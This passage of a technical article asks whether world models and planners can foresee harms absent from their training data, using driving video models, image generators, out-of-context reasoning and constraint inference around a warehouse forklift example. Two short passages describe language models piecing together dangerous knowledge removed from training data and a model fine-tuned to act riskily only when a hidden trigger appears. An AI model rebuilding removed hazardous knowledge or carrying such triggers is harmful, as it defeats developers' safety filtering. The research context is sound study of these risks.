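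Searching for the best plan makes such errors worse. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner can favour acts precisely because the model is too optimistic about them. Suppose a planner considers 20 dangerous routes, and the model has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a safe shortcut, independently of the others. The chance that at least one looks like a safe shortcut is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and the planner will choose such a route if it also looks fastest.

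### Driving models half a second before a crash

Real driving models are much larger than most of the networks in these studies, and they predict video instead of a single number. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests how they behave just before a crash. It compares two existing models, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), with one the researchers built, which they call a neutral world model. All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a video. Each takes the current camera image and the path the car will follow, and generates the next 25 frames.

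The neutral model learned from nuScenes, a public collection of routine city driving, and MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos of real accidents. The training gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that contain other road users. Without this, the road and background dominate, because a pedestrian about to be hit may occupy only a small patch of the image.

The researchers tested the models on 100 accidents from MM-AU that were not in the training set, all involving the car with the camera. They started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received the image at that moment and the path the car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. Every scene ended in a crash, so a good model should predict the crash more often as the starting point gets closer to impact.

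Vista and GEM predicted more crashes when they started closer to impact, but few from any of the four starting points. The table gives their results at 0.5 seconds and their false alarms on footage in which nothing went wrong.

| Footage | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds before a real crash (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Uneventful clips from the accident collection (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
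| Routine city driving (100 clips) | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

*Share of generated videos that contain a crash.*

With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals for the top row are about 5% to 16% for Vista, 7% to 20% for GEM and 78% to 91% for the neutral model. The gap between the neutral model and the other two is far too large to be chance. The difficulty of predicting far ahead doesn't explain the existing models' misses either, since other drivers can change very little in half a second.

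A planner learns little from a crash-free video from Vista. Vista generated no crash in 91% of the scenes that were about to end in a crash, and in 98% of the uneventful clips. By Bayes' rule, a crash-free video from Vista multiplies the odds of a crash by 0.91/0.98, or about 0.93. A crash-free video from the neutral model multiplies them by 0.14/0.92, or about 0.15.

### Four ways to miss a crash

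The researchers sorted the crash-free videos at 0.5 seconds by what happened instead of the crash. In some, the other road user changed speed or direction, and in others they faded out of the picture. Sometimes the camera car left the path the researchers had specified, for instance by slowing down. In the remaining videos, the two vehicles moved in step so the gap never closed, or the scene froze or broke down.

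The camera car leaving its path was the most common of these for both Vista and GEM. Together with matching speeds and frozen scenes, it accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes. In one example, a van crosses in front of the camera car and they collide, but the van vanishes in Vista's video and the camera car stops in GEM's. In another, the camera car runs into the back of the vehicle ahead, but the two stay the same distance apart in Vista's video and the lead vehicle speeds away in GEM's.

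A predicted video in which the car leaves its given path is especially misleading for a planner. If the planner is evaluating carrying on but the video shows the car braking, it will wrongly judge carrying on to be as safe as braking. Training on a warehouse log full of last-moment stops would cause the same error.

The test has some weaknesses. People judged by eye whether each video showed a collision, though they saw the videos in random order and didn't know which model had made each one. Each model generated one video per scene, so the results don't show whether a model never produces a given crash or sometimes does. Unlike Vista and GEM, the neutral model also learned from the collection that supplied the test scenes, which gave it an advantage in recognising that style of footage. It differs from them in several ways besides the accident videos, so the gap between 9% and 86% doesn't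 measure the effect of those videos alone.

Its training data was also very unlike real driving. Crashes made up 41% of the examples, after the researchers repeated the clips with turns to balance the driving manoeuvres. A model trained on so many crashes might predict them everywhere. The uneventful clips from MM-AU test for this because they look like the accident footage. The neutral model predicted crashes in 8% of them, compared with 86% of the clips that came before real crashes. But that 8% is only four of 50 clips, against one each for Vista and GEM, and its confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The uneventful clips also come from early in each recording, before anything abnormal happens. Near misses between cars would be a harder test.

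A false alarm matters more when it alters a safety-relevant comparison, such as which plan ranks as safest. Wang and colleagues call any error that does this decision-critical. The planner may still choose the best path if the model predicts a crash on every available one, but it takes a worse path if the model wrongly predicts a crash only on the good one.

### From better predictions to better choices

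The researchers then used the predictions to choose between routes, scoring each one with their hand-written rule. Safe distance, progress and comfort have weights of 5, 5 and 2, and the safety term that multiplies them equals 1 if the generated video shows nothing coming within half a metre of the car. Otherwise the term is

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{t_c}{4},$$

where $t_c$ is the time in seconds until the first such approach, in a forecast that covers 4 seconds. A predicted near-contact after one second therefore cuts the score to an eighth of what it would have been. Vista and the neutral model used the same rule, so any difference in their choices comes from the videos.

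One test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores driving plans against recorded real scenes. Two existing driving systems each proposed a route, and the researchers kept 200 scenes in which one route scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Using Vista's videos to choose between the routes gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 using the neutral model's videos. Always choosing the better route would have given 0.959.

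Choosing a route at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on these scenes, because the worse route scores between 0 and 0.2. Based on the same figures, Vista picked the better route in an estimated 58% to 66% of the scenes, and the neutral model in roughly 77% to 82%. So Vista's videos contain a little useful information about which route is better. The scenes were chosen because two systems disagreed sharply on them, and the scores would be different in ordinary traffic.

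The other test took place on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, where a safety operator drove a van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. Helpers pulled the dummy across the van's path in six trials, some in snow and some with the dummy coming out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial the researchers picked five moments before the dummy started to cross and five while the van was responding to it. At each moment the models had to choose between carrying on and braking, and a choice counted as correct if it matched what the operator had done.

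Before the crossing, Vista made the right choice every time and the neutral model did at 27 of 30 moments. All three of the neutral model's errors were to brake at the last moment before the dummy moved. During the crossing, the neutral model chose to brake at all 30 moments and Vista at only 9. In one case, Vista's video kept the dummy at a constant distance from the van, as though the dummy were moving backwards at the van's speed, and carrying on scored 0.75 against 0.59 for braking. The neutral model's video showed the van closing in, and carrying on scored 0.06 against 0.98 for braking.

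Five moments from one crossing resemble each other closely, so the 30 moments are closer to six independent observations. The models also made their choices from recordings. They couldn't have controlled the van, because the neutral model needs about 23 seconds to generate one video. Still, the neutral model chose correctly even though it had never seen the van, its camera or the dummy, so what it learned from accident footage applied beyond those accidents.

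### Adding danger from a simulator

Real accident videos are hard to obtain, and the drivers in them rarely take the particular action a planner needs to evaluate. *ReSim* gets its dangerous examples from the CARLA simulator, where crashes hurt no one. The 88,000 simulated clips include both cars driven by a competent autopilot and cars driven at random. The rest of the data consists of 4 million clips of web driving videos and 85,000 real recordings with precise labels for the car's movements. CARLA supplied about 2% of the clips, whereas crashes made up 41% of the training examples in the Wisconsin study.

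This approach targets the problem of cars that leave their specified path. ReSim's researchers measured the gap between the path they requested and the path shown in the video, using real recordings from a dataset that ReSim had not trained on. The gap was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the simulator clips and 0.86 with them. The paths in that test came from competent drivers, so including bad driving in the training data improved accuracy even on ordinary driving. For dangerous paths, the evidence is a survey in which people preferred ReSim's videos to those of other models, both for realism and for how closely they followed the path.

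ReSim also learns its scoring rule, using a separate network trained on simulated drives to predict the simulator's penalty score, which counts collisions and driving too slowly, among other faults. The researchers tested the combination on 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving systems failed and the other succeeded. Each system alone scored about 47 out of 100, and always choosing the better route would have scored 94.2.

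| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Vista, with a score derived from Vista itself | 59.2 |
| Averaging the two routes | 66.8 |
| ReSim, without simulator clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim, with simulator clips | 74.1 |

The simulator clips therefore added 4.4 points, a modest part of ReSim's advantage over Vista. But in both versions of ReSim, the scoring network had learned about crashes from the simulator, so the result doesn't show how well a system trained only on normal driving would do. These figures also can't be compared directly with the Wisconsin ones, because the scenes and scoring rules differ.

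### Searching a model for bad outcomes

Both remedies change the training data. It might be enough, though, to search harder through what a model can already produce. A diffusion model generates a different video for each sample of starting noise, so a crash that it predicts once in a thousand tries would almost never appear in a test that takes one video per scene. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, look for such videos deliberately. A planner that uses their method picks the act $a$ whose worst plausible outcome is least bad:

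$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\;\max_{\epsilon}\;C\big(f_\theta(\epsilon,o,a)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the starting noise, $o$ is what the cameras have recorded so far, $f_\theta$ is the world model that turns these into a video, and $C$ measures how bad the video is. For Vista, the noise consists of 921,600 numbers, far too many to search at random.

The StressDream method therefore refines one sample of noise step by step. After each video, it gives a second model, which can answer questions about videos, a question such as "does a collision occur?" It compares the probabilities the second model assigns to "yes" and "no", and adjusts the noise to make "yes" more likely. A further term in the calculation keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Without this term, the search produces crashes by distorting the picture, for example by warping a vehicle as it slides backwards.

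StressDream works well when the world model has seen failures. Seo and colleagues trained a robot-arm model on about 150 recordings for each of six tasks, including both successes and failures. The model's videos showed 54% of the failures in a test set without StressDream and 94% with it. The search could produce a spill from an open bag of coffee beans, but not from a closed bag or from an open bag of sticky sweets, so it didn't simply make everything go wrong.

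They also used the search to examine successful demonstrations, of which they had 40 recordings for each task. If StressDream could turn a recording's predicted outcome into a failure, they gave that recording a tenth of the normal weight when they retrained the robot's controller. This raised the controller's success rate from 39% to 71%. Some of the successes had presumably involved luck, and a model trained on failures could help identify them. In the warehouse, the same procedure might separate drivers who kept a safe distance from those who avoided hitting someone by luck, but only if the world model could already predict what hitting someone looks like.

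Seo and colleagues tested this condition with two versions of Vista, the original and one trained further on data that included collisions. Because both versions share the same starting point, this comparison isolates the effect of the training data better than the Wisconsin one. When StressDream steered the original version towards a collision, a separate model that checks whether videos match a description gave the results low scores, below those of videos that the collision-trained version generated without steering. In an example from the paper's appendix, the original version removes the other vehicle from the scene, as Vista did with the van in the Wisconsin tests.

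However, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the search is only local. The final noise lies close to the starting noise, so failing to find a crash doesn't prove that the model could never generate one. They also define a plausible outcome as one that the model's learned distribution supports. Under this definition, a crash that is likely on a real road but that the model never produces counts as implausible, so StressDream can't warn about it.

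For driving models that predict video, these experiments support much, but not all, of the narrow reading of step 2. On that reading, a model predicts only outcomes like those it has recorded, but the original models sometimes predicted crashes and chose routes somewhat better than chance. The accidents in the data also didn't have to match the danger closely. Simulated crashes improved ReSim's choices in real streets, and dashcam accidents were enough for the neutral model to brake for a dummy on a cart. A model with no accidents in its data at all is a harder case, because it would have to infer the danger from other things it has learned about heavy objects and the people in front of them.

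## Working out the cost from facts the model already has

A planner's training data may contain no examples of a forklift hitting a person, but it may show a forklift hitting a pallet and, separately, what a heavy blow does to a body. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. If learned models have this ability, they could predict an injury that is missing from their training data.

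### Contact, injury and price

Suppose a forklift can injure someone only by hitting them. Then

$$P(\text{injury}\mid\text{straight, occupied})=P(\text{contact}\mid\text{straight, occupied})\times P(\text{injury}\mid\text{contact}).$$

No trip in the log gives the left side directly, but other data may give each part of the right side. Suppose pallets sometimes stand on the walkway, and a forklift that drives straight at one nearly always hits it. People can step aside, and the model has seen how often they do so for hand trucks, so it puts the chance of hitting a person lower, at 0.6. It estimates the chance of injury after contact from data on falls. A fall from 46 centimetres ends at 3 metres per second, about the speed of a forklift. If one such fall in ten causes an injury, the second estimate is 0.1 and the product is 0.06.

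The true figure is 0.5, so this estimate is about eight times too low. One reason is that an 80-kilogram person landing at 3 metres per second has 360 joules to absorb, whereas a 4-tonne forklift at that speed carries 18,000 joules and keeps rolling. But the planner doesn't need an accurate figure to choose between the routes. With each injury counted as 10,000 seconds, it scores driving straight at 610 seconds and going round at 14. Its estimate would have to be another 150 times lower for the two routes to score the same.

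The log has no examples of driving straight at a person, but it covers each part of that event separately. To combine them, the planner relies on the assumptions that people and pallets get hit in similar ways and that a blow from a forklift does at least as much damage as a fall. The log can't confirm these assumptions. They are the kind of outside knowledge about the effects of actions that the causal hierarchy theorem requires.

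The planner can't work out from either factor that an injury should count as 10,000 seconds, because the company chose that number. A planner that counts only time might still learn to go around a person if it has seen a collision with a pallet block the route for ten minutes. But it would be avoiding the person only because of the delay, as it does with pallets, and it would hit a person to avoid a pallet if the pallet took longer to clear away.

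### Physics learned from video

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch to continue simulated scenes of balls and blocks from their opening frames. In the simplest scenes, a ball rolled at constant speed. When the ball's speed and size were within the training range, a 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.012 in the ball's speed, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a bigger model reliably reduced it.

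Results were better for new combinations of objects. In each scene, a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight kinds, fall and collide, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers held back ten of these for testing, and people judged whether each generated video looked physically implausible.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
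|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the top row included every pair of object types, so the model had seen each kind of two-object interaction. It still got two thirds of the new scenes wrong. The variety and quantity of training data increased together, so the table doesn't separate their effects, but the results on familiar combinations barely changed.

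Kang, Yue and colleagues also tested chains of events, which are closer to the forklift case, where injury follows contact. Half of the training videos showed two balls colliding, and the other half showed a ball bouncing off a wall. When tested on balls colliding near a wall, the model correctly predicted both the collision and the rebound.

The failures suggest that the models matched new scenes to similar ones from training. One model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed a slow ball's course partway through, apparently because the nearest example was a fast ball going the other way. Another, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square, and it made this kind of switch in all 1,400 test cases. Comparisons between pairs of properties showed that the models matched scenes by colour first, then size, then speed, and by shape last.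 If a warehouse model worked this way, it might continue a scene with a person in an orange jacket as though the person were an orange traffic cone.

They concluded that video models would not learn physical laws through scaling alone. Later results are more favourable, at least for models that start with broad training. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training penalised differences from the correct video and included no equation of motion. Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

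After the training, five of the six reproduced a subtle property of pendulums, which is that wide swings take longer than narrow ones:

$$T(\theta_0)=T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\right).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the widest angle of the swing in radians and $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing. The period at 60° is 7.1% longer than at 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, but the models still learned it.

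The researchers also halved the shaking partway through, stopped it or switched it to something else. These changes were unlike anything in the training data, so a model could not succeed by replaying a familiar video. The most accurate model, Wan, followed 60 of the 63 altered cases, four others each followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest followed 27. A planner needs the same ability because it has to predict the results of acts that nobody has taken.

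Two of their findings are less encouraging for the forklift case. When one model, Hunyuan, received a single picture of a lamp held out at 60°, the lamp in its video stayed still in the air. When it received two seconds of footage ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. Hunyuan had learned the law but failed to work out from one picture that it applied. A blow from a forklift is also a brief impact, and the models learned brief impacts less faithfully than sustained motion, in tests that included a block rocking on its base.

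Long chains also remain difficult. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning in video models, found that scores were generally lower when the result of one law was the starting point for another. Scores were also lower on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws. Those regularities may be enough for the planner at the walkway, which only has to predict a collision often enough to go round.

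### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

Image generation provides the most direct test of whether harm can appear in a model's output without appearing in its training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model repeatedly, changing only the training images. An automatic classifier labelled 96,000 of their 7.94 million images as unsafe, for reasons including violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. They trained one version without the unsafe images and others on datasets that were 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% unsafe. Each version then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

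| Unsafe share of training images | All unsafe outputs | Violence | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 7.1% | 5.1% |

*Share of generated pictures that the classifier judged unsafe.*

Removing every flagged image from the training data lowered the rate of unsafe pictures by less than half. Violence, the category closest to the forklift case, depended less on unsafe training images than nudity did. The model trained on no unsafe images produced violent pictures at 70% of the rate of the model trained on the most, and nudity at 53%.

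The original classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the dataset using only images that four separate classifiers all judged safe. The rate of unsafe outputs was still 13.6%. It was higher, 23.1%, when they trained on 1.5 million real photographs, filtered by the original classifier, instead of the synthetic pictures used in the main experiment. The rate also depends on which classifier judges the outputs. For the model trained on no unsafe images, the four classifiers' figures ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, though all four rated it safer than the models trained on more unsafe data. Results also varied between training runs, with the rate averaging 17.7% across five runs, compared with 21.8% for the unfiltered data.

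Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe images to the model's capacity to compose unsafe content from individually safe images. They inferred this by ruling out alternatives and did not trace any particular image back to its parts. Some of the knowledge may also have come from outside the image data, because the system processes prompts with a separately trained text encoder. The rate for the filtered data was 14.7% with a standard encoder called CLIP and 9.6% with a version of CLIP that its developers had trained to unlearn unsafe meanings. The encoder's training therefore affects the rate, though changing the encoder did not eliminate the unsafe images.

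Another experiment fits the explanation. The researchers trained the filtered model a little longer on about 3,000 attractive images, all of which the four classifiers judged safe. Its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the extra training raised the rate by making the model more capable and its pictures more realistic.

The result supports the idea that a model can produce a harm it has never seen, but it doesn't fully settle the forklift case, because the prompts asked for the harm. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, only about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the training data, which the researchers attributed to classifier error. When a planner asks what happens if the forklift drives straight ahead, the model has to predict the injury without anyone mentioning it.

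### Facts that no single document states

A language model could work out that a forklift is dangerous without training on any accident reports. One document might give the forklift's weight, another its stopping distance, and a third the force that breaks a shin. In out-of-context reasoning, a language model combines facts from across its training data to reach a conclusion that appears in no single document. The facts are not in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

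In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this because a model might piece together dangerous knowledge that developers may have removed from its training data, using hints scattered through the rest. The same ability would help here, since a model that can recover a deleted recipe for a weapon might also recover a deleted fact about injuries.

Their experiment with cities shows how such an inference works:

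1. The researchers start with a language model that already knows where the world's cities are.
2. They pick a city and replace its name with a code such as "City 12345".
3. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small new dataset. Each document gives only the distance or direction between the coded city and one other city.
4. They ask the model for the city's real name and for further facts about it, with none of the documents in the prompt.

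A single distance places the city on a circle. A second distance usually leaves two possible places, and a third shows which is correct. The model can therefore identify the city from several documents together, even though no single document identifies it, provided that it can connect the distances to what it already knows about geography.

In another task, the documents contain inputs and outputs of a hidden function. Countless functions turn 1 into 5, but if the documents also show that 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 11, the examples point to $3x+2$. According to Treutlein's summary of the results, GPT-3.5 could write such functions as computer code, invert them and combine them with other functions. It did this for simple rules, including adding 14 and multiplying by 1.75, without seeing examples in the prompt or writing out its reasoning.

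Other experiments show that the ability can be patchy. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested abduction, which is inferring the best explanation for an observation. They used three fictitious chatbots, two of them from earlier research. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned language models on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of its conversation. Then they put sample replies into the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaves.

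GPT-4o named Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German, so the replies raised the odds by a factor of about five. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and after vowel-heavy replies it named Axolotl less often than before. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. Both models are from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the much stronger models that have followed.

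In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more vowel words. A version already trained on the description of Axolotl reached 50% vowel words after four stages, while a version without that training took seven. Training on descriptions alone made the behaviour easier to learn, even though the model rarely applied them when given only examples in a prompt.

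Researchers partly understand how the models do this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these tasks with Gemma 3 12B. They found that in many cases fine-tuning had done little more than add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in one direction. In one task the model learned to choose safe options over risky ones, though none were labelled as safe or risky. Many of the words most closely associated with the resulting vector concerned caution or reduction. Training a steering vector directly also produced the same generalisation.

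They hypothesize that the original model already represents the hidden concept and uses it in many ways. Fine-tuning would then only have to push the model towards that concept for it to use everything it already connects with it. This would explain how a model could learn a city's identity from distances and then answer questions about its food. It also suggests that fine-tuning could not do the same for injury if the model had no concept of it, because there would be nothing to push the model towards.

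The results also depended on which layers were fine-tuned. When all of them were, the model almost completely failed to generalise on the city and function tasks, probably because it overfitted to the training examples. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer worked better. In another task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. So a model can learn a pattern without being able to use it to answer a different kind of question.

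### Simulating events that no car recorded

Some companies now build simulators expecting broad training to cover events missing from their own records. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but the company wants to simulate events they never encountered. Its announcement shows clips of a tornado, an elephant in the road, a flooded street and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can also change what the car did in a recorded drive, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

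The announcement doesn't report how accurate these simulations are, and none of its examples shows a person being hit. It shows that training on a broad range of videos can produce convincing scenes that a fleet hasn't recorded, but it isn't evidence that the outcomes are right. Genie 3 also doesn't test learning from normal events alone, because such a large collection of videos probably includes falls and crashes.

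The accuracy of counterfactual predictions would be hard to test on real drives because nobody can replay a drive with a different decision. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the CARLA simulator, which can run the same scene several times. In the first run, the car follows its original path while something happens, such as another car pulling out. In the second, the car changes its timing and the rest of the scene repeats exactly, which gives the correct answer to the "what if" question. The third keeps the new timing but leaves out the event, for comparison. This method can check predictions only in simulation, and only for changes in when the car moves along its path.

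Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) describe a reversal of trust in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. Engineers can check a conventional simulator's components against physics or recorded data, then use it to judge an untested driving system. When the simulator is a generative world model, the simulator itself is untested, and its "safe" outcomes are unverified in situations its data don't cover.

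They propose five levels of evidence. At the first, the simulated world looks real, and at the second, it responds differently to different acts. The third requires developers to state the conditions in which the model is valid, and the model must detect and reject cases outside them. The fourth requires a way to tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving system, and the fifth requires a measured match between simulated and real results. When Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, the one with the better-looking videos was worse at following the requested acts. Convincing videos are therefore poor evidence that a simulator is ready to be used for judging dangerous acts.

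Generated tests can also make a driving system look more dangerous than it is. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how thoroughly such tests cover driving conditions, warns that generated rare events may contain unrealistic motion or contradict the map. It recommends checking each simulated failure before counting it as evidence against the driving system.

### When the parts combine

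The experiments suggest that a model can work out an unseen harm if its training data contain the parts of that harm. The warehouse log lacks these parts because it contains nothing about weight, contact or bodies. Video from the warehouse would show contact with pallets, and ordinary text would add what happens to people. Seeing each part once may not be enough. In the experiments by Kang, Yue and colleagues, models handled new combinations reliably only after seeing the parts combined in many ways.

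The model must also represent the parts of a situation separately. If it has learned "straight crossing, 10 seconds" as a single fact, it has no separate representation of what stands in the way, so it doesn't apply what it has learned about injuries. The video models that turned a blue ball into a blue square had this kind of problem, because colour and shape had always gone together in training. A language model with a general concept of injury can apply it to a forklift, a ladder or a conveyor belt.

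Finally, a long record in which nothing bad ever follows must not override the combination. Suppose the parts give the planner an injury estimate of one half for driving at a pedestrian, and that it treats this estimate as worth ten observed trips. Now it sees $n$ drivers head for an occupied walkway and brake in time, and it mistakes each trip for a case of driving straight across without harm. Its estimate becomes

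$$\frac{5}{10+n}.$$

After 1,000 such trips the estimate is about 0.005, which gives driving straight an expected cost of about 60 seconds, so the planner still goes around the pedestrian. After about 12,500 trips the estimate falls below 0.0004 and the planner drives at the pedestrian. A large driving dataset can contain millions of clips. If one clip in a hundred showed a close call that ended well, 4 million clips would include 40,000 of them.

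Neural networks don't update by this formula, but the driving models that missed nearly all crashes when predicting half a second ahead behaved as if they had done something similar. If the warehouse log recorded braking as a separate action, those 12,500 trips would be evidence about braking, and the planner's estimate for driving on would still be one half.

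## Inferring the cost from what other people avoid

In the warehouse example, drivers could have saved 4 seconds on each of 100,000 trips by driving straight at an occupied walkway, but none did. They took the direct route on all 900,000 trips when the walkway was empty, so they evidently cared about the time. Their detours are therefore evidence that something was wrong with the direct route when the walkway was occupied. The comparison of the harmless and dangerous worlds left this evidence out because it took the drivers' routes as given.

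Constraint inference means working out an unstated limit or cost from the attractive options that competent agents pass up. It could give a planner some idea of the cost missing from the log.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. An agent gets more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the shortest route crosses a lower bridge. In the real world there is a lion on that bridge, but there is none in the simulator where the agent trains. An agent that follows only the reward takes the lower bridge and gets eaten. If it had watched an expert take the longer route over the upper bridge, it could have inferred that it should avoid the lower one, without knowing why.

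### What one detour reveals, and what 100,000 do not

To turn the detours into numbers, we need a model of how drivers choose. In a logistic model, a driver usually picks the cheaper option, and the odds of picking the dearer one shrink exponentially as the gap in cost grows. Suppose that each second of difference counts as one unit in the exponent. Let $c$ be the hidden expected cost of driving straight at an occupied walkway, in seconds. The direct route then costs $10+c$ and the detour costs 14, so

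$$P(\text{round}\mid\text{occupied})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c-4)}}.$$

With no hidden cost, drivers would detour on about 1.8% of trips, or one in 56. With a hidden cost of 5,000 seconds, they would almost always detour. If the drivers know which of these two worlds they live in, seeing one detour therefore multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by about 56. An earlier planner gave the dangerous world a probability of 1 in 10,000 and drove at the pedestrian. After seeing one driver detour, it would raise that probability to about 1 in 180. Its expected cost for driving straight would rise from 10.5 seconds to 38, so it would detour too.

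If the model of the drivers is right, the whole log leaves no doubt that a cost exists, but its size is less certain. The table gives the probability of seeing 100,000 detours and no crossings for several values of $c$.

| Hidden cost $c$ | Probability of 100,000 detours in a row |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | practically zero |
| 10 seconds | less than $10^{-107}$ |
| 14 seconds | 1% |
| 15.5 seconds | 36% |
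| 16 seconds | 54% |
| 20 seconds | 99% |
| 5,000 seconds | 100% |

The probability climbs from almost nothing to almost 1 around $4+\ln(100{,}000)$, or about 15.5 seconds, and then flattens. The log is less than twice as likely if the cost is 5,000 seconds as if it is 16, and almost equally likely at 20 and 5,000. More trips hardly help, because ten times as many detours raise the threshold by only 2.3 seconds.

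The 15.5-second threshold also depends on the assumed noise. At one unit per second, the model predicts that drivers would go round an empty walkway on about 16,000 of the 900,000 trips, but they never did. To explain that, the model has to make drivers more consistent, at about 3.4 units per second or higher, and at 3.4 the threshold for the hidden cost falls to about 7.4 seconds. If drivers always choose the lower-cost route, their detours show only that the hidden cost exceeds 4 seconds, since any larger cost would produce the same behaviour.

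Inferring that the hidden cost exceeds 4 seconds is enough for the original decision, because the detour takes only 4 seconds longer. The size of the cost matters when circumstances change. Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the usual detour, and going round now takes two minutes. A planner that inferred a cost of 16 seconds scores driving straight at 26 seconds and going round at 120, so it drives at the pedestrian, while a planner that inferred 5,000 seconds waits.

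Records of people taking longer detours would narrow the range. If drivers still went round when doing so added ten minutes, the hidden cost would have to exceed roughly 600 seconds. A learner can also seek out such records. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chooses starting points and goals where a new demonstration would be most informative. In simulation and on hardware, this method located hidden limits more accurately than choosing demonstrations at random. It looks for where a limit lies, but the same approach could seek out longer detours.

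### Shortcuts that nobody took

Robots and cars have far more than two routes to choose from, so a learner also has to work out which part of a rejected shortcut was the problem. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that demonstrators complete each task at the lowest cost they can while obeying a limit that the learner doesn't know. The learner knows the cost of each path and how the vehicle can move. Any possible path that costs less than the demonstrated one must then break the hidden limit, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The method samples many of these lower-cost paths and looks for a forbidden region that touches every one of them and none of the demonstrated paths.

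In a small test, the forbidden region was a U shape on a grid of 25 cells, which allows $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible regions. Four demonstrations left 256 candidates when used only as proof that the cells they crossed were safe. Taking into account the shorter paths that the demonstrators had passed up reduced these to three. No further demonstration could separate those three, because no shorter path passed through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

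Chou and colleagues also prove that a learner can be certain only about the outer shell of a forbidden region, roughly one step deep. Any shortcut through the middle must also cross the edge, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why nobody took it.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the same idea in terms of probability, which lets the learner rank one candidate limit against another. For demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and a set $C$ of forbidden paths, the likelihood is

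$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}[\xi\notin C]}{\sum_{\xi'\notin C}e^{\beta R(\xi')}}.$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, $R(\xi)$ is its known reward, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick the best path. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\xi\notin C]$ is 1 if the path is allowed and 0 if not, so forbidding a path that somebody took makes the likelihood zero. Forbidding a path that nobody took removes a term from the sum in the denominator and makes every demonstrated path more probable. The increase is largest when the forbidden path had a high reward. In the warehouse, forbidding the direct route across an occupied walkway raises the probability of each recorded detour from 1.8% to 100%.

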